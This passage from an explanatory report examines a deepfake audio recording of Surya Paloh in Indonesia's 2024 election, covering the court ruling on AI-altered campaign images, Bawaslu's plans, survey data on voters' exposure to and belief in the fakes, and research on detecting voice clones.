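An advocate, Gugum Ridho Putra, had already petitioned the Constitutional Court for a rule of this kind, filing as a voter on 27 November 2023. The court heard his revisions on 22 January 2024, according to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Advocate Revise Petition on Election Contestants’ Personal Images* (2024). NasDem happened to deny the Paloh recording on the same day.

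Gugum objected that election participants could present heavily altered pictures and voices as authentic. He wanted the court to forbid this, or at least to require a clearly readable notice of any digital or AI manipulation. His petition also covered vote-buying and campaigning by officials related to candidates.

On 2 January 2025 the Constitutional Court of Indonesia granted a small part of the petition (*Summary of Decision for Case Number 166/PUU-XXI/2023*, 2025). The election law includes a participant's "self-image" in its definition of campaigning, and the court ruled that any photos or images used for this purpose must be original, recent and not "excessively" edited or manipulated with AI. The judges reasoned that excessively altered pictures could mislead voters and so violate the constitution's guarantee of honest elections.

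The verdict covers only pictures and neither approves nor prohibits cloned voices. Gugum had asked the court to include voices too, but it held that adding his proposed wording to the article on campaign material would amount to writing a new rule. It said lawmakers could consider the idea when they revised the election law.

The verdict also does not define "excessively". Prabowo's campaign had used AI to turn him into a chubby cartoon character for banners and T-shirts, according to Rayda. Nobody would mistake the cartoon for a photograph, so the KPU or a court would have to decide whether it misled voters in the way the judges meant.

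The new rule would not have affected the Paloh recording, because the recording was audio and the rule governs how candidates present themselves, not how others portray them.

In another passage of the summary, the judges recalled an earlier decision, No. 59/PUU-XXII/2024, in which the court had widened the term "campaign organizers" to include "any person", and said the same meaning applied to the ban on vote-buying. If courts extended it to the ban on attacking opponents, Bawaslu might no longer have to connect a forger with a campaign team, though it would still have to find the forger. But the court was not considering the ban on attacks in Gugum's case, and the definition of campaigning still refers to participants and people they appoint.

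Gugum also wanted candidates who benefited from vote-buying to risk disqualification, even if someone else bought the votes. The court refused, partly because it considered "benefited" too relative a term. That objection would apply even more strongly to deepfakes, because if the rule punished whoever gained from a fake, an opponent could forge a clumsy recording praising Gibran and then demand that the KPU disqualify him.

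### Preparations for 2029

Bawaslu's plans for the next national election are at an early stage. Habibie (2026), in *Jurus Bawaslu Hadapi Ancaman Deepfake Pemilu 2029*, reported in September that the agency was teaching its staff what AI is, how it works and how they might use it. Lolly Suhenty, a member of Bawaslu, said that regulation had to come first and that she hoped lawmakers would give the agency clearer authority over AI. Habibie (2026), in *Bukan Sekadar Medsos, Bawaslu Bidik AI dan Ekosistem Digital untuk Pemilu 2029*, reported that on 30 November the agency launched the method for its election vulnerability index, which is meant to anticipate where problems will arise, including those involving AI.

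The agency's South Sulawesi office has gone further in working out what it could do under existing law. *Bahaya Deepfake Intai Pemilu, Bawaslu Sulsel Siapkan Jerat Hukum Pengacau Berbasis AI* (Alfred, 2026) describes its six steps. Staff identify the content, check whether it is authentic, establish who is responsible, find the rules that might apply, compare the facts with each element of the offence and recommend what to do. Andarias Duma, who leads the office's legal division, acknowledged that no campaign rule explicitly mentions deepfakes, but argued that Bawaslu could still apply older provisions, including those on electronic information and personal data.

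This procedure would run into difficulty with the Paloh recording at the authenticity check and probably stop at the next step, because the maker is unknown. Andarias listed anonymous accounts among the things that make online supervision harder than watching a rally. He also worried that a fake released in the quiet period just before the vote could do damage even if the candidate quickly exposed it.

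Jumali (2026), in *TikTok Luncurkan Fitur Deteksi Deepfake untuk Politisi dan Figur Publik*, reported on 20 November that a new TikTok feature lets politicians and prominent creators find and report AI content that uses them without permission. A platform can remove such a post without knowing who made it. But a tool that searches for faces could miss a cloned voice played over an unrelated picture. The feature also relies on politicians to report fakes, and they may not report those that flatter them.

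The government can order a takedown without knowing who made a recording, so it could act against an anonymous audio fake more easily through an order than through a prosecution. Under Kominfo's 48-hour deadline, an order issued on the day of NasDem's denial would have given Instagram until 24 January to act. By then the recording had been online for at least three days, and removing it from Instagram would not have removed the copies that people had saved and forwarded in private chats.

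## How many voters heard the recording and believed it

About two weeks after the recording appeared, interviewers played it to a national sample of Indonesian voters. Of the sample, 23.2 percent had come across it before and 17.6 percent thought the conversation had really happened. The ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, ran the survey with the pollster Lembaga Survei Indonesia (LSI).

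### The questions and the answers

The survey was a panel: interviewers spoke to people face to face between 17 and 27 November 2023, before the official campaign, and went back to the same people between 2 and 9 February 2024, in its last days. Each round covered 2,020 people in 34 provinces, and 1,919 people took part in both. According to Muhtadi and Wihardja, the pollsters chose villages at random and then people within them, and matched the sample to the population by gender, age, religion, ethnicity and province. A simple random sample of this size has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Sampling by village makes the margin somewhat wider, because neighbours tend to resemble each other.

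In February the interviewers played everyone the Paloh recording and the video of Prabowo speaking Arabic. After each one, they asked whether the person had seen it before and whether the conversation or speech had really taken place.

| Fake | Had met it before | Thought it happened | Doubtful | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paloh and Anies | 23.2% | 17.6% | 68.4% | 14.0% |
| Prabowo in Arabic | 18.6% | 28.2% | 60.4% | 11.4% |

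The Arabic video had reached fewer people but convinced a larger share of them. It showed a moving face and accused nobody, so viewers had less reason to reject it. NasDem had also denied the Paloh recording within days. The survey can't separate these explanations.

Interviewers also asked about the video of Suharto campaigning for Golkar. Nuurrianti Jalli and Wihardja write in *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on ISEAS's commentary site Fulcrum, that 14.5 percent thought it was authentic. Suharto had been dead for 16 years, so some of these people may have taken the video for archive footage, and others may have said yes without much thought. If careless answers also account for part of the 17.6 percent, the Paloh recording persuaded fewer people than that figure suggests.

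Most people who were asked whether they believed the recording had never heard it until an interviewer played it, so the 17.6 percent who believed it can't be taken as the share of voters it fooled during the campaign. Muhtadi and Wihardja don't report belief separately for people who had already heard it. From the published totals, the share of that group who believed it could be anywhere from zero, if no believer had heard it before the interview, to 76 percent, if every believer had. If belief was equally common among those who had heard it before and those who hadn't, about 4 percent of voters had both heard the recording and believed it by early February.

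There is no strong reason to assume that belief was equally common among people who heard the clip in a survey and those who came across it elsewhere. Someone who found it online may have seen NasDem's denial beside it, which would make belief less likely. But a voter who received it from a trusted relative might have believed it more readily than one who heard it from a survey interviewer.

The 23.2 percent figure depends on voters' memories. Some may have said yes by mistake because they had read about the scolding or had heard the similar fake of Megawati and Ganjar. Others may have scrolled past the clip and forgotten it. Pollsters can estimate how many people wrongly say they remember a clip by asking about one that never circulated, but Muhtadi and Wihardja don't mention doing this.

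### Loyalty and belief

Muhtadi and Wihardja mainly wanted to know whether political loyalty affected who came across the fakes and who believed them. They tested for selective exposure, in which supporters seek out information that suits their candidate and avoid information that doesn't. They also tested for selective belief, in which people accept or reject a claim depending on which candidate it helps or harms.

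For this they used data from the 1,919 people who took part in both rounds. They compared the scores from 0 to 10 that each person gave the three pairs in November with that person's February answers. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome vary with several factors at once. The estimate for Anies, for example, compares people who gave the other two pairs the same scores and were alike in gender, age, income, education and religion.

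The estimates are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20 percent chance means odds of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. Here the odds ratio is how many times higher or lower the odds of believing the clip are with each extra point of support for a candidate. A ratio of 1 means that support makes no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that supporters are less likely to believe the clip.

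The table below uses invented numbers for illustration, because Muhtadi and Wihardja plot their odds ratios on charts without printing the values. It assumes that a voter who gives Anies a score of 0 has a 20 percent chance of believing the recording, and that the odds ratio is 0.95.

| Score for Anies | Odds of believing | Chance of believing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 20.0% |
| 1 | 0.238 | 19.2% |
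| 5 | 0.193 | 16.2% |
| 10 | 0.150 | 13.0% |

A ratio that looks very close to 1 can therefore still put several percentage points between a candidate's firmest supporters and everyone else.

In the real data, people who were more inclined in November to vote for Anies were less likely to believe the recording in February. The result was statistically significant at the 95 percent level, meaning that a difference this large would appear less than 5 percent of the time if support for Anies were unrelated to belief. People inclined towards Anies or Ganjar were also less likely to believe the Arabic video, but this was significant only at the much looser 85 percent level. Support for Prabowo made no difference.

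Anies's supporters may have had reasons besides loyalty to doubt the recording, which was indeed fake. They had probably listened to him more than other voters had, and were more likely to have heard that he and NasDem had rejected the clip. But other answers in the same survey suggest that loyalty played a part, because knowing how Anies talks wouldn't explain them. People inclined towards Anies were more likely to believe a false claim that Gibran had spent 500 million rupiah of public money on a fake Australian degree, and less likely to believe a false claim that Anies had taken money in a corruption case.

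Muhtadi and Wihardja found that people who liked Anies were less likely to believe the recording. They had also expected supporters of Prabowo and Ganjar to be more likely to believe it, but they report no such result.

They found no significant link between preferences in November and having come across the recording. When they used the February scores instead, they found that people who leaned towards Prabowo were more likely to have come across it. They present this as a robustness check that makes the evidence for selective exposure "even stronger".

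This overstates what the second analysis can show. The recording first appeared in January, so it could have influenced voters' preferences in February, though not in November. Someone who heard it, lost faith in Anies and moved to Prabowo would appear in the February data as a Prabowo supporter who had heard the recording. So would someone who already supported Prabowo and heard it from like-minded friends. The February scores can't distinguish the first case, which would be evidence that the fake changed votes, from the second, which would be evidence of selective exposure.

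Even with the November scores, preference and exposure could be linked without either causing the other, because heavy users of social media might both prefer a certain candidate and see more viral clips. Muhtadi and Wihardja partly addressed this by adding internet access to the analysis, and the original results held. People with access were more likely to have come across both fakes, but no more or less likely to believe them. People who had finished upper secondary school or university were less likely to believe either fake than people who had not completed primary school.

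### Can voters hear that a voice is cloned?

Jalli and Wihardja write that 60 to 75 percent of respondents "could identify" deepfakes. This range seems to come from the "doubtful" answers, which made up 60.4 percent for the Arabic video and 68.4 percent for the Paloh recording. But people can doubt a clip without identifying it as fake. The interviewers gave respondents no option to say plainly that the conversation never happened, so "doubtful" had to cover both people who were certain it was false and people who were unsure. Some doubters may have remembered the denial without noticing anything wrong with the voices.

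Interviewers also warned respondents that some of the written claims in the survey were fake. If this warning came before the deepfakes, it could have made respondents more likely to doubt those too. Muhtadi and Wihardja don't give the order of the questions.

A person who doubts every political recording would get a perfect score on a test containing only fakes, so researchers also have to play genuine ones.

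Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested how well people detect clones of 220 American speakers, made with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs. One group of 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified about 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. Another group of 304 heard pairs of clips and judged whether both had the same speaker. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they said yes about 80 percent of the time. Listeners were somewhat better at spotting clones in longer clips. The Paloh recording lasted 57 seconds, while the study's clips averaged about five, and many Indonesians already knew both voices, so they may have had an easier task.

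Newer research suggests that people have become more likely to doubt real voices without getting better at spotting fake ones. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online listening game in which 1,768 people judged genuine clips and fakes from 138 speech systems. Accuracy on fake clips was 71.2 percent, close to the 72.9 percent in a similar game in 2021, but accuracy on genuine clips fell from 72.7 to 64.1 percent. Part of that fall may be due to the clips, since some of the genuine speech came from collections that didn't exist in 2021. Players caught only 61.3 percent of fakes from commercial systems, which forgers can now pay to use.

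Listeners did worse in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, in which Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark which parts of a clip sounded synthetic. On clips that were synthetic throughout, they did worse than chance. The sample is small, and marking the right stretch of speech is harder than judging the whole clip.

Müller and Choong used only English, and Barrington and colleagues recorded only native English speakers. Indonesians may be better at detecting fakes of Indonesian voices. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that native speakers have an advantage in their own language, although Müller and Choong found no significant advantage for native English speakers.

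In a poll of 1,000 Indonesian adults in late 2024, 70 percent were at least fairly confident that they could identify AI-generated content on social media and 26 percent were not, according to Luminate's *Indonesia faces unique threat from AI manipulation, research shows*. Among the third of respondents who thought AI had little or no effect on their political views, 42 percent lacked that confidence. VOI's *Ipsos Survey*, a news report on the same poll, misreports this figure in its headline as the share of all Indonesians who can't tell AI content from original content. None of these figures measures ability, and the poll was conducted online, so it missed Indonesians without internet access.

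### Did the recording cost Anies votes?

Muhtadi and Wihardja put their exposure and belief figures under the heading "Low Exposure, Low Impact". "Low Exposure" is at least debatable, since a quarter of a very large electorate is a lot of people. They have little evidence for "Low Impact", because they did not measure the recording's effect on votes. Jalli and Wihardja are more careful in their article, where they write that the effect of the two fakes on votes "remains uncertain".

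The official result limits how much the recording could have mattered. Prabowo won 96.2 million of 164.2 million valid votes, or 58.59 percent, according to ANTARA's *Prabowo declared president-elect by poll body* (2024). Anies won 24.95 percent and Ganjar 16.46 percent. Prabowo finished 55.2 million votes ahead of Anies and about 14.1 million above the 50 percent he needed to avoid a runoff. If 23.2 percent of voters came across the recording, that is about 38 million people. More than a third of them would have had to switch to Prabowo because of the recording for it to have spared him a runoff. Nothing in the survey suggests an effect close to that size.

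A smaller effect is harder to rule out. In November, before the recording existed, the same survey had put Prabowo on 45.3 percent, Ganjar on 23.7 and Anies on 22.4, according to Fulcrum's *Indonesia's 2024 Presidential Campaigns*. Among respondents who chose one of the three, Anies had 24.5 percent, almost exactly his share in the election. The big change was between the other two candidates. Fulcrum's *Indonesia's 2024 Presidential Election* reports that almost a third of Ganjar's early supporters had moved to Prabowo by February.

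Nobody knows how Anies would have done without the recording, so his steady share doesn't show that it did him no harm. He might have gained two points from the debates and lost two to the fake, or gained and lost nothing, and the final count would be the same.

Still, there are good reasons to think the effect was small. Anies's strongest supporters, who had the most votes for him to lose, were the least likely to believe the recording. Its main complaint, that he was doing badly in the polls, was already well known. ISEAS's *Disinformation and Election Propaganda* (2025), a longer study of the same survey by Wihardja, Muhtadi and Lee Sue-Ann, found that changes in exposure to disinformation or propaganda were not enough to sway swing voters, but that changes in their beliefs did go with changes in their vote. The study treats belief as the cause, but voters who had turned against a candidate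 for some other reason might also have become more willing to believe bad things about him. It includes a chapter titled *AI-Generated Deepfakes and Their Impacts on Voting Behaviours and Preferences*, but its published summary gives no estimate for the Paloh recording.

Internationally, the "deepfake election" that many people feared did not happen in 2024 or 2025, according to CIVICUS (2025), a global alliance of civil society groups.

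More than one voter in six believed a fairly crude fake after hearing it once. Experts had thought its phrasing unnatural, and its targets had rejected it more than a week before the interviews began. A better voice clone with a better script might have convinced more people.

A fake can also do damage without convincing anyone. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants mostly disbelieved altered videos of the politicians Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma, but thought less of both afterwards. The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters, and fact-checks didn't reverse it. If Indonesians reacted the same way, the recording may have affected some of the 68.4 percent who were doubtful,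 as well as some of Anies's supporters.

But most of that damage had faded by the end of the week, and the Paloh recording was online at least 24 days before the vote. Its effect would probably have faded by election day, except among people who kept hearing it or first heard it in February. The videos of Pelosi and Buma also showed them voicing extreme views that contradicted their own, which is much more shocking than a party chairman complaining about polls.

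The faked voices may not have added much to the story's effect on voters. Gillian Murphy and colleagues found that amateur deepfakes could put people off voting for a politician, but not consistently more than plain text did, according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*. The story that Paloh was disappointed was already circulating in Indonesia as a Facebook post.

A later case suggests that fakes matter more when people are already angry. A viral deepfake of a former finance minister helped fuel protests in August 2025, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Elites vs. Ordinary People*. But the deepfake drew on real economic grievances, and online outrage turned into street demonstrations only after a police vehicle ran over and killed a motorcycle taxi driver. There was no comparable anger when the Paloh recording spread.

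The February interviewers could have directly estimated the recording's immediate effect by playing it to a random half of the sample before asking about voting plans, and to the other half afterwards, then comparing support for Anies in the two groups. This test would not have measured the effect of getting the clip from a friend, and it would have risked harming Anies's candidacy days before the vote.
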